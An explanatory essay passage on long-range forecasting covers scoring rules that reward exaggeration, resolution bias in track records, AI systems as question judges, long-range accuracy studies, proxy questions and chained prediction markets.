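A fixed date suits a question such as world output in 2050, because nothing that happens in 2035 can settle it. A deadline question can close early without changing its meaning. Trigger events are most useful for judgement questions, where the writer cares less about the year of resolution than about waiting until someone can judge the answer.

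Peter McCluskey's Manifold market on a plan for safe AI development settles one year after Metaculus's question on the date of AGI resolves, or is void if no AGI comes by 2050. The extra year gives experts time to react to AGI. Yes and No holders would wait equally long, so the timing of payment favours neither side. If traders get their stakes back when the market is void, they also don't need to lower their bids to allow for the chance that AGI never comes.

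The Manifold market depends on a Metaculus question, so any problem with that question also affects the market. Metaculus's definition of general AI includes robotics, so AI could transform research and office work years before it meets that definition. The market's rules also don't quite match the question, because they describe what happens if it "resolves as YES", although its answer is a date.

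McCluskey tries to limit other disputes in advance. The AI systems that help judge the market must decide whether at least 90% of leading AI developers have agreed on a plan. To count as clear, the plan must be about as specific as the Apollo programme was two years before the Moon landing. At least two thirds of well-informed people must also agree that its benefits substantially outweigh its risks. McCluskey asks the judges to read these terms as people would have understood them in March 2025, and promises not to trade. These criteria still leave a lot to judgement, but they give a trader in 2026 a much better idea of the standard than the market's title alone would.

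A trigger can also serve as a deadline. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* lists several events and resolves Yes for each one that happens before the first AI system with a score above 95% on a proposed AGI scale. The scale compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten equally weighted areas of ability. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 58%. The market counts the first system "eventually judged" to pass, so people may learn only later that the deadline has gone by.

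Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting methods, has proposed that a tournament or market could put off judging most of its questions until shortly after AGI arrives, perhaps on the condition that it arrives within 30 years. Writing exact criteria and checking answers are among the main costs of forecasting today. With AGI, an evaluation group might check answers more cheaply and accurately, and forecasters could take on questions that are too hard for anyone to judge now. Gooen thought there was more than a 20% chance that legal contracts would still hold for what felt like at least two years after AGI, long enough to award the prizes.

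One critic replied that a chance of never getting a result acts like a tax on improving forecasts, which would be about 80% if contracts had only a 20% chance of surviving. Gooen answered that some of those lost cases matter less, because a prize is of little use to a forecaster who has died or no longer needs money. The critic also pointed out that people can't learn from their mistakes if every result arrives decades later. Another objection was that forecasters would have to predict the views of a judge much smarter than themselves, who might still give only a probability.

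Gooen gave the idea a 2% chance of being considered useful within ten years, but thought it could be worth millions of dollars if it was. The objection about learning seems the strongest, because it would still apply even if everyone trusted the contracts and the judge. It is weaker if AGI is only a few years away, and a tournament could include some questions that resolve sooner.

### AI systems as judges

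AI systems can already settle many ordinary questions. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions in autumn 2025, on subjects such as court cases, diplomacy and company regulation. All were due to resolve by the end of that year. In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered each question. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also assessed the 131 questions on which their answers differed.

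An expert forecaster then checked a random sample of 100 of the 1,499 answers and found four mistakes. One Yes should have been No, one No should have been Yes, and two questions should have had no answer because the necessary data were not available. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an accuracy of about 95%, with a plausible range from 90% to 98%. The human check took an average of 13 minutes per question, so avoiding it would save a lot of time on a platform with thousands of questions.

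These results are less informative about judging a 2050 question early. The test questions covered a few months, and their deadlines had passed before the agents began. To settle a deadline question early as No, a judge must show that the event can no longer happen. FutureSearch, the company behind the study, reports that the agents found it hard even to establish that something had not happened, particularly for obscure official decisions that leave little trace online. The agents were also reluctant to void questions. Gemini never did so, and the full system caught only one of the three cases in the human sample. More sources will disappear and more terms will change meaning over 24 years than over a few months.

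Repeated checking also raises the chance of a false Yes. Suppose an AI judge checks once a year for 23 years whether some event has happened, and wrongly finds a Yes in 1% of checks. If the errors are independent, there is about a 21% chance of at least one false Yes, and an early-closing clause would end the question at the first one. For an event with a true chance of 2%, traders would mostly be betting on whether the judge makes a mistake. The risk should be smaller in practice, because today's models are better than those in the study and real errors would often repeat rather than occur independently. A platform could reduce it further by having a person confirm any early Yes.

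### How a time-averaged score rewards exaggeration

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and several other sites that use the same software have averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open, so a forecast that stood for twice as long counts twice as much. In 2021 Sempere and Lawsen proved that this method is not proper when one answer can close the question early.

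In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it doesn't happen by then, it won't happen at all, but the question stays open for a full year before it resolves No. A forecaster reports some probability p for the first two weeks and 0% after that. If the answer is Yes, the question closes after two weeks and her average score is (1 − p)². If it is No, p counts for 2 of the 52 weeks and her 0% forecast scores a perfect 0 for the other 50, so her average is (2/52)p².

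Let t be the true chance of Yes and f the early period's share of the full term. Her expected score is

t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)f p²

Lower is better. Raising p slightly reduces the first part at a rate of 2t(1 − p) and increases the second at a rate of 2(1 − t)fp. The best report is where these rates are equal:

p = t / (t + (1 − t)f)

With t = 0.10 and f = 2/52, this gives 74%. The forecaster expects a score of 0.026 if she reports 74% and 0.081 if she honestly reports 10%.

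A forecaster gains by exaggerating the chance of Yes in the first two weeks because the site changes the weight of those weeks once the answer is known. They make up her whole score if the answer is Yes but only one twenty-sixth of it if the answer is No, so she gets the full benefit of exaggerating when she is right and only a very small penalty when she is wrong.

As f gets smaller, the best report approaches 100% however unlikely the event is. Sempere and Lawsen use the example of an event that has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question. For a forecaster who believes 1%, the formula gives a best report of 88%. Sempere and Lawsen get 99.86% because their calculation uses 1 for t instead of 0.01.

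Long questions make f small. Suppose a question runs for 23 years, with a 5% chance of resolving Yes at the end of the first year and otherwise a certain No at the end. Then f is 1/23 and the best first-year report is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/23) = 0.55

or about 55%. It halves the expected score, from 0.045 to 0.023. A reader who saw 55% on such a site would think the event more likely than not, when the forecaster believed there was a 19-in-20 chance that it would never happen.

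Few real questions have all their risk in the first year, but the incentive remains when the risk is spread out. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening over 23 years, with the same chance in each year that it hasn't yet happened. A first-year forecast makes up the whole score if the question closes after one year, half of it after two years, and one twenty-third if the question runs to the end. This weighting makes the best first-year report about 50%. If nothing has happened by the twelfth year, the best report is about 15%, while the honest forecast is 11%. The score rewards forecasts that start much too high and then fall steeply. Forecasts on Good Judgment Open's question about Thailand's prime minister also started too high.

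This can affect forecasters even if they don't calculate any of it. Sempere and Lawsen point out that people may treat a good score as a sign that they are forecasting well, and those who happen to exaggerate in the right places rise in the rankings. Good Judgment recruits its "superforecasters" from the top 2% on the public site. The same flaw can reward pushing a crowd's average forecast towards 0% or 100%. If an event has a 60% chance of happening by the middle of a question's term and no chance afterwards, a forecast of 75% scores better on average than one of 60%. Sempere and Lawsen think this probably had only a small effect on earlier research that favoured the practice.

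### Fixing the weights in advance

Sempere and Lawsen's solution is to divide by the full scheduled term, even if the question closes early. In their example, the first two weeks then count for 2/52 of the score whether the answer is Yes or No. The expected score becomes

f[t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p²]

and the best report is p = t, whatever the value of f. The method works because it treats each day as a separate small question with a weight that nobody can change later.

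Since at least 2021, when a question resolves early, Metaculus has given every forecaster a score of zero for the time between the resolution and the scheduled close, and included those zeros in the average. Metaculus calls this "score truncation", but Sempere and Lawsen use "truncate" for the opposite practice, in which a site shortens the period over which it averages.

Under the correct method, a successful forecast earns very few points when the question resolves early. On Metaculus's Baseline score, where higher is better and a constant 50% earns zero, someone who forecasts 80% gets 68 points if the answer is Yes and the question runs its full term. If a 23-year question resolves Yes after one year, the same forecast earns about 3 points. This often surprises new users, and Metaculus's help pages include an entry titled "Why did I get a small score when I was right?"

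A platform can also close a question to new forecasts long before the date it asks about. If Metaculus does this in 2030 for a question about 2100, an answer that becomes known in 2060 doesn't affect the weights. Metaculus also sometimes uses a "spot" score, which counts only the forecast standing at one specified moment. Neither arrangement gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate early on, but a spot score doesn't reward them for updating afterwards.

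How far the sites that Sempere and Lawsen criticised have changed is less clear. Good Judgment told them that it already knew about the problem and had raised it during the US government forecasting tournament that made its methods known, but that other participants had voted against correcting it. Its private platform for superforecasters did use a proper scoring rule, but the reply, as Sempere and Lawsen report it, includes no plan to change the public site. Anyone who relies on a public forecast from Good Judgment Open should check the site's current scoring rule, especially if only a Yes can close the question early.

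Even a proper scoring rule can fail when a forecaster is impatient. Sempere and Lawsen quote one of the top 1% of forecasters on CSET-Foretell, a site that used the same kind of score. The question was whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against a large technology company by January 2025. A Yes would bring a lot of points soon, but a No would probably take years, and by then, the forecaster wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

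Suppose a forecaster on the 23-year question with a 5% chance of Yes after one year gets her points only at resolution and values them 4% less for each year she has to wait. Under Sempere and Lawsen's corrected rule, her best first-year report is about 11%. That is much closer than 55% to the 5% she believes, but it is still more than double.

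## What track records show about long-range questions

The track record of earlier forecasts on deadline questions can be a misleading guide to how far to trust a forecast for 2050, even if every forecaster is honest and the scoring rule is proper. Most deadline questions can close early only if the answer is Yes, so their first answers to enter the record are all Yes.

### How early answers distort a record

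Suppose a platform opens 1,000 deadline questions with 23-year terms on the same day. Each event has a 30% chance of happening within the term, and its yearly chance stays constant until it happens. One forecaster knows this and gives every question 30%, while another gives every question 90%. The platform scores each opening forecast when its question resolves.

The share of events that happen in the first t years is 1 − 0.7^(t/23). After five years this is about 7.5%, so about 75 questions have resolved, all of them Yes. The other 925 are still open and don't count.

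| Years since opening | Questions resolved | Share resolved Yes | Average Brier score for 30% | Average Brier score for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 100% | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 144 | 100% | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 22 | 289 | 100% | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 1,000 | 30% | 0.21 | 0.57 |

For 22 years, the record seems to show that events with a forecast of 30% always happen. During that time, the perfect forecaster's score is about twice as bad as the 0.25 earned by saying 50% every time, and the forecaster who exaggerates appears to be very good. The ranking reverses only when 700 No answers arrive at the deadline. The problem here is the sample of questions, and the score for each question is fine, whereas some sites have used time-averaged scores that are themselves improper.

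Questions about whether something will last have the opposite bias, since only a No can come early. Real platforms also mix long and short questions, which hides the distortion. If this platform had also run 1,000 one-year questions, each with a 30% chance of Yes, then after five years its 30% forecasts would seem to come true 35% of the time. The error would look small even though every 23-year question that had resolved by then had resolved Yes.

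### Allowing for questions that are still open

The simplest remedy is to score a whole cohort together. A platform would count a question only after its stated resolution date, even if the answer came years earlier. It would then score the 75 questions answered early at the same time as the other 925. State-at-a-date questions mostly avoid the problem, because their Yes and No answers arrive at the same time.

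The drawback of this rule is a very long wait. Metaculus started in 2015, so under the rule its record could not yet include any question with a term longer than about 11 years.

Survival analysis allows an earlier check. When a trial ends with many patients still alive, medical researchers use it to count the time those patients have survived so far, even though they don't know how long each will live. Similarly, if a question has stayed open for five years, that is evidence that the event is not very frequent.

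In the example, the 1,000 questions were open for about 4,810 question-years during the first five years, counting each question only until it resolved. Seventy-five events happened in that period, a rate of about 1.56% a year. At that rate, about 30% of the events would happen within 23 years, which matches the perfect forecaster's number. Chance could easily move this estimate anywhere from 24% to 36%.

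The method assumes a constant yearly rate. Suppose that only a tenth of the 30% probability fell in the first five years, as might be true of events that depend on AGI. Then about 30 questions would have resolved, and the same calculation would give only 13% for the full term. A correct forecast of 30% would look more than twice too high. Five years of results can test only what forecasters expected in those five years, so it helps to ask them for probabilities by earlier dates too, such as 3% by year five and 30% by year 23.

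### The same flaw in tests of AI forecasters

Researchers who test AI forecasters rarely want to wait for events to happen, so they "backtest" by giving a system only information from before a past date and asking it questions that have since been resolved. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this can give the answer away. If a time traveller from 2035 asks an already resolved question about whether people will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be Yes, because nobody in 2035 could know that it was No.

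A real example is whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, a reasonable question in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a Yes before then. A system that knew it was being tested in 2025 on questions with known answers could therefore work out that the answer was No without knowing anything about her health.

Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in existing tests. In one dataset of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, at least 3.8% had resolved early, so answering them required no forecasting. In another, of questions resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%. These shares are small because most questions in such tests have short terms. In the example with 23-year questions, a test after five years would contain only questions that had resolved early, and a system that answered 100% every time would get a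 perfect score.

The proposed solution is to use only questions for which every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the test. This is the same as the cohort rule, and it leaves very few long-range questions.

Writing questions afterwards from news reports creates a related problem, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the details give away the answer. Even simple classifiers used such clues to answer more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

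### Accuracy at longer distances

There is little good evidence about how accurate long-range forecasts are. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, most arguments rely on a few anecdotes about famous successes or failures, and a well-designed experiment would take at least ten years to produce results.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a hobbyist site where anyone can post a prediction and judge the result. The data went back 13 years, but fewer than 3% of the predictions were made more than five years before the answer.

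| Time from forecast to resolution | Predictions | Brier score | Expected score if well calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

Surprisingly, scores were better on more distant questions. The last column shows the score these forecasters would have expected if events had happened exactly as often as they said. It improves by almost the same amount, so the gap between actual and expected scores stays between 0.022 and 0.024. People gave more extreme probabilities on distant questions, yet the gap barely changed, which suggests that those questions were easier.

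Rethink Priorities also found that events happened less often than people predicted, especially when the forecasts looked further ahead. A rough correction based on forecasts looking more than five years ahead would lower a 50% forecast to 32% and a 30% forecast to 15%, though Rethink Priorities warns against relying on these numbers. It suggests that people hesitate to give a plausible story a low probability when it has a long time to come true.

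Both results could come partly from the way the analysis measured distance. It used the time until a question actually resolved, not the time until its stated resolution date. In the example of 1,000 questions, 711 take more than 22 years to resolve, and only 11 of those resolve Yes. In that group alone, the 30% forecasts look far too high but get a good average score, about 0.10. The same forecasts score 0.49 on the questions that resolve within five years. Most PredictionBook questions asked whether something would happen, so some of this effect is likely, but measuring it would require sorting the questions by their stated dates.

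Comparing forecasts made at different times on the same question is more informative, because it removes differences in difficulty between questions. An earlier analysis that Rethink Priorities built on did this for PredictionBook and Metaculus and found that forecasts generally became more accurate as resolution approached. Each question can therefore be harder to forecast further in advance even if the average score across questions improves with longer time horizons, because people ask easier questions about distant dates. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

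The earlier analysis also estimated how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance. Fitting one type of curve to the same PredictionBook data gave about 18 years, and fitting another gave less than a day, so the data are too weak for a reliable estimate.

Metaculus also has little long-range data. In 2023, only eight of its resolved questions had forecasts from five years before resolution. In the Rethink Priorities data, the community's average score on 798 resolved questions worsened from 0.151 for forecasts made less than a year ahead to 0.169 for the group with the longest range. Intrade's prices were also less accurate far from expiry, though perhaps partly because traders had to wait longer to be paid.

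### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

The best long record comes from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would test and officially declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. All of these periods had ended by 2022, so the researchers could score every forecast, including those about events that never happened.

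| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** share of events that happened | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Brier score for always forecasting that share | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Brier score, non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Brier score, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| **Borders:** share of events that happened | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Brier score for always forecasting that share | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
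| Brier score, non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Brier score, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

All the scores get worse over longer periods, but this doesn't prove that the forecasters knew less about the distant future. Few of these events happened within five years, and forecasters can easily score well on rare events by giving them all a low probability. Someone who always forecast the share of events that actually happened in each period would also have scored worse over longer periods.

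A fairer measure is how much lower the forecasters' scores were than this benchmark. On borders, they were about a third lower at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth lower at 25, so the forecasters' advantage did shrink over longer periods. The nuclear specialists' scores were about two thirds lower at 10 years and about half lower at 25. These fractions are approximate because the published scores are rounded. The benchmark is hard to beat because it relies on knowing how many of the events would happen, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997.

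The type of question mattered at least as much as the horizon. The specialists' 25-year nuclear forecasts scored 0.05, slightly better than anyone's 5-year border forecasts, although the two kinds of event were about equally common. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the requirements for building a bomb are much better understood than the causes of secession. Specialist knowledge improved the nuclear forecasts but not the border forecasts.

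The nuclear result depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared nuclear weapons in these periods, and two of them count twice because both groups forecast them. The list also included countries such as Sweden and Brazil, which a careful newspaper reader could have dismissed. Even so, the specialists did more than tend to say No. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the declarations that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-specialists.

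The researchers chose questions about things that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance. They acknowledge the objection that they asked easy questions in a calm period of history. They also expect accuracy to fall faster when the rate of change is unstable. If AGI arrives well before 2050 and speeds up events, forecasts made today could lose accuracy faster than those made in 1997 did.

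### How recent forecasts of AI have turned out

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined the results.

Participants had expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. On four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Three of the measures were scores on standard tests for language models, and the fourth was the year in which AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, an outcome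 that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

The Olympiad question is open to the bias from early answers, because if AI had still been failing in 2025, the question would have had no answer yet and would not have counted. The test scores don't have this problem, because the best score on a given date is known whether progress was fast or slow. Without the Olympiad question, the averages rise to about 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts, so the participants still look too cautious, but slightly less so.

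They were too optimistic about some other technologies. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually did. Across all the resolved questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

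More recent evidence also shows that people underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts about the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

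Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had passed $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year. By September the best score was 94%.

Todd published these results in October, before the year was over, and the timing could have affected which forecasts looked wrong. The best score on a test can only rise, so a forecast is clearly too low as soon as an AI system beats it, but nobody can be sure that a forecast is too high until the deadline. A count of settled forecasts in October would therefore overrepresent forecasts that were too low.

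This bias could have made underestimation look more widespread than it was, but it can't explain a result as extreme as FrontierMath's, where the final answer for 2026 will be at least 94%. Results from the tournament's questions about test scores also suggest underestimation, so the underestimation seems real.

These forecasts were also not independent. If AI progresses faster than people expect, forecasts of test scores, revenue and research may all turn out too low together. Paleka and colleagues describe how a forecaster can exploit such links by betting everything on one outcome, such as who will win an election, and making every other forecast fit it. If the guess is right, the forecaster may top the rankings. Similarly, eighteen months of fast progress is closer to one observation than to dozens. It supports forecasting faster progress in the near future, but it is weaker evidence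 about which forecasters have better judgment.

A different sample of forecasts suggests almost the opposite. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the best-known public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The four misses included predictions that AI would write 90% of code and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The other seven were still open and didn't count.

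Here the order in which predictions resolve makes forecasters look too optimistic. The boldest predictions tend to have the earliest deadlines, so their failures enter the record while more cautious predictions are still open. In the ledger, a prediction that comes true a year late also counts as a miss, just like one that never comes true, though Todd would consider the late one fairly good. To judge whether AI forecasters are usually too fast or too slow, readers should therefore check which forecasts have been left out because they are still open.

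The same applies to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which immediately counted as a large error for forecasters whose median date was 2059. If AI makes no progress for decades on another problem with a similar forecast, the forecasters' success won't appear in any record until the 2050s.

### Does near-term skill carry over?

Hardly anyone has a long-range record, so readers often rely on people who have done well on short-range questions. As a partial test of this habit, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero.

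The most accurate short-term forecasters in the tournament had no common view of the long-term risks, so a reader can't use short-term scores to pick a side in the dispute. Their disagreement doesn't show that good short-term forecasters are bad at long-term forecasting, because nobody knows the answers for 2100. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were also only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

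Some questions that resolve in 2030 will be a harder test. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

In the older study, the nuclear specialists led at 5 years and were still ahead at 25. The later lead doesn't by itself show that their skill lasted, because the periods overlap. Pakistan's tests in 1998 counted as a Yes for the 5-year, 10-year and 25-year forecasts made in 1997, so one good judgment improved all three scores. A better test would compare accuracy in the first five years with accuracy on events that happened later.

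The 1997 group's forecasts of nuclear war show another limit. The specialists gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the non-specialists gave 18%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, they would have scored worse, even if their reasoning had been just as good. For the 100 years to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same forecasts, 40% and 42%, so even a reader who fully trusted the specialists' record would have learned almost nothing from it about the risk over that period.

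AI forecasters now have excellent short-term records. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer 2026 round of *FutureEval*, Metaculus's forecasting contest, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In spring 2025 the gap was about 20 points. Alexander argues that researchers now need to find out how this success declines on less ordinary questions. They have no quick way to do so for long horizons. Backtesting 25-year forecasts would require a system with no information about the past 25 years, and Paleka and colleagues found signs that models can have information about events after their official cutoff dates.

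Combining forecasts has helped at both short and long range. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. Tetlock and colleagues found that combining them helped most at 25 years, where a simple average did slightly better than a more complex method. They suggest that forecasters' disagreements about such distant events were mostly random error, which an average can cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, such as underestimating how fast AI will progress.

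## Ways to reward forecasters before the question resolves

A platform that pays forecasters in 2030 for their predictions about 2050 needs something to score them against by then. It could use an event that happens sooner, next year's market price, the judgments of other forecasters, or the years that have already passed without the event. All of these give forecasters money and feedback decades earlier, but they can also reward something other than accuracy about 2050.

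### Proxy questions

A proxy question resolves soon, and its answer is informative about a later question. In a talk at the Global Priorities Institute, *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, Tereick uses the example of whether AI will have superhuman abilities on a broad range of cognitive tasks in 50 years. A possible proxy for this question is whether an AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years.

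Tereick judges a proxy by its sensitivity, the chance that it comes out Yes if the later answer will be Yes, and its specificity, the chance that it comes out No if the later answer will be No. If both were 100%, the proxy's answer would always match the later one.

Suppose a forecaster gives a Mars colony before 2050 a 20% chance, and the proxy is whether a crew will land on Mars before 2036. She thinks 60% of the futures with a colony include such an early landing, and 90% of the futures without a colony don't. The chance of an early landing is then

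0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.20

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a crew lands in time, a 12% chance that a crew lands in time and there is a colony in 2050, and an 8% chance that there is a colony in 2050 without a timely landing. If a crew lands in time, her forecast for the colony should rise from 20% to 0.12/0.20, or 60%. If not, it should fall to 0.08/0.80, or 10%. She can expect the landing question, used as a proxy, to remove a quarter of her uncertainty about the colony, measured by p(1 − p).

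A proxy can be useless even if one of the two probabilities is perfect. If the proxy is whether a colony will exist before 2036, a Yes is never misleading. But if only 2% of the colonies founded before 2050 would come that early, the answer removes, on average, less than 2% of the question writer's uncertainty. Asking whether any spacecraft will land on Mars before 2036 has the opposite fault, because a Yes is almost certain with or without a colony.

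Even a good proxy rewards people only for forecasting the proxy. Another forecaster might also give the early landing a 20% chance, but think it would raise the chance of a colony to only 30%. If he agrees that the chance without an early landing is 10%, his forecast for 2050 is 14%. Both forecasters get the same score in 2036, and nobody learns which of them understood the link between a landing and a colony. The Olympiad example has the same limit. AI systems reached gold-medal level in 2025, which would have rewarded people who expected fast progress, but forecasters can still disagree about what that result implies for the 2070s.

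Tereick suggests using a "truth serum", a scheme that compares people's answers, to reward forecasts of the link between the proxy and the later event. Each forecaster gives the probability of the proxy and the probability of the later event if the proxy comes out Yes. The platform scores the proxy forecast in the usual way. It then picks two other forecasters at random and finds the one whose proxy forecast is closer to the first forecaster's. The platform penalizes the first forecaster unless that person's conditional forecast is also the closer of the two to hers.

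This method assumes that people who have learned the same deep facts will agree on both numbers. A forecaster who shares the common view of rockets but has noticed a serious problem with growing food on Mars risks a penalty for a correct forecast.

### The search for informative proxies

Tereick recommends that experts write the proxy questions and skilled forecasters supply the probabilities, because an expert can think of possibilities that a good forecaster would never consider. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a similar division of labour on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the population below 5,000.

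The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Participants named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by dates such as 2030, 2050 or 2070 and that would greatly change their estimate of the risk. The researchers turned these into 75 precise questions. After a quick screening, eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of the remaining questions, and 11 experts each rated a random few. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

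McCaslin and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, an alternative to p(1 − p):

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Let U be extinction and c a Yes on the proxy. The proxy's score is the share of the entropy that a respondent expects the answer to remove:

1 − [P(c) × H(P(U | c)) + P(not c) × H(P(U | not c))] / H(P(U))

By this measure, the Mars landing proxy would score 21%. The real questions did much worse.

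| Question | Date | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, housing or work | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| AI investment is high, but safety is hard and gets little political attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
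| No AGI exists that also does well on tests of whether it is safe | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the main problems of controlling superintelligence | 2027 | 0.3% | Not asked |

The last row shows the popular question that superforecasters found most informative. They rated 13 of the interview questions, and nine of those were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving in 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

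One person could shift these averages a great deal. A superforecaster gave the 2030 question about people losing access to money and voting a 0.5% chance of a Yes, but said that a Yes would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The question scored 25% based on this person's answers, compared with an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. The comparison with popular questions is also based only on the superforecasters. Among the experts, a popular question about AI matching human intelligence by 2040 scored 4.2%, higher than any of the 2030 questions.

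Good proxies were also hard to recognise in advance. During the screening, the researchers' colleagues guessed which questions the experts would value. A question about AI systems buying goods on their own ranked in the bottom half, and the researchers included it only as a check, but the experts ranked it second among the 2030 questions.

The most discouraging result for early rewards is that the experts expected a typical 2030 question to remove 0.6% of their uncertainty about AI risk, compared with 5.9% for questions dated between 2040 and 2070. A proxy that resolves soon may therefore provide little information about the distant outcome. AI risk is an especially hard case, and a subject with more visible milestones, such as a Mars colony, should offer better proxies.

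Anyone can now forecast the four most informative questions. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs each with the question about extinction, in a series that runs until July 2100.

### Markets that pay next year's price

A chained market replaces one long contract with a series of short ones. In the simplest version, a Yes share bought in 2027 pays whatever a Yes share costs in the 2028 market. The 2028 market pays the 2029 price, and so on until the last market, which pays according to the real answer.

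The blog post *Iterative Prediction Markets* proposes a slightly different rule. In its example, about whether anyone will discover faster-than-light travel before 2030, traders in 2024 would bet on whether the 2025 market leaned towards Yes or No 30 days after it opened. One reader pointed out that this rule destroys information. If the question is whether a die will land on six in 2030, every market leans towards No, so the earlier markets should all fall to about 0% although the true chance is 17%. Paying traders the next market's price avoids the problem, because a trader who expects a price of 17 cents will pay about 17 cents.

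Traders in the last market want to match the real answer. If traders in the market before it expect this, they want to match the real answer too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year's market.

A chain alone doesn't remove the cost of waiting. Suppose safe savings pay 4% a year, the market pays no interest on positions, and a trader expects next year's price to be 30 cents. She will pay up to 28.8 cents for a Yes today, and she will buy a No only if a Yes costs at least 32.7 cents. Next year's traders face a similar gap, and over 23 links the gaps add up to a range from 12 to 72 cents, the same range as for the hypothetical contract that pays in 2050. The same reader made the related point that a price of 90 cents should climb by about a cent a year.

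Interest on positions would close those gaps, but critics also object that traders who share an error may lose nothing by it until the last market in the chain. Suppose the true chance is 30% but Yes trades at 60 cents in every market. A trader who knows better buys No for 40 cents. A year later, Yes still trades at 60 cents in the next market, so she gets her 40 cents back and earns nothing for being right. She can repeat the trade every year, but she may not profit until the last market.

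She can still profit without prices becoming fully correct. If the price of Yes falls by 3 cents a year, her No gains 7.5% in the first year on top of the interest. If the error disappears steadily over all 23 years, she gains only about 3% in the first year and might prefer to own shares in companies. The chain therefore works best when news arrives regularly. For a late-news question such as the presidential election of 2100, a chain would pay people for decades to predict each other's guesses.

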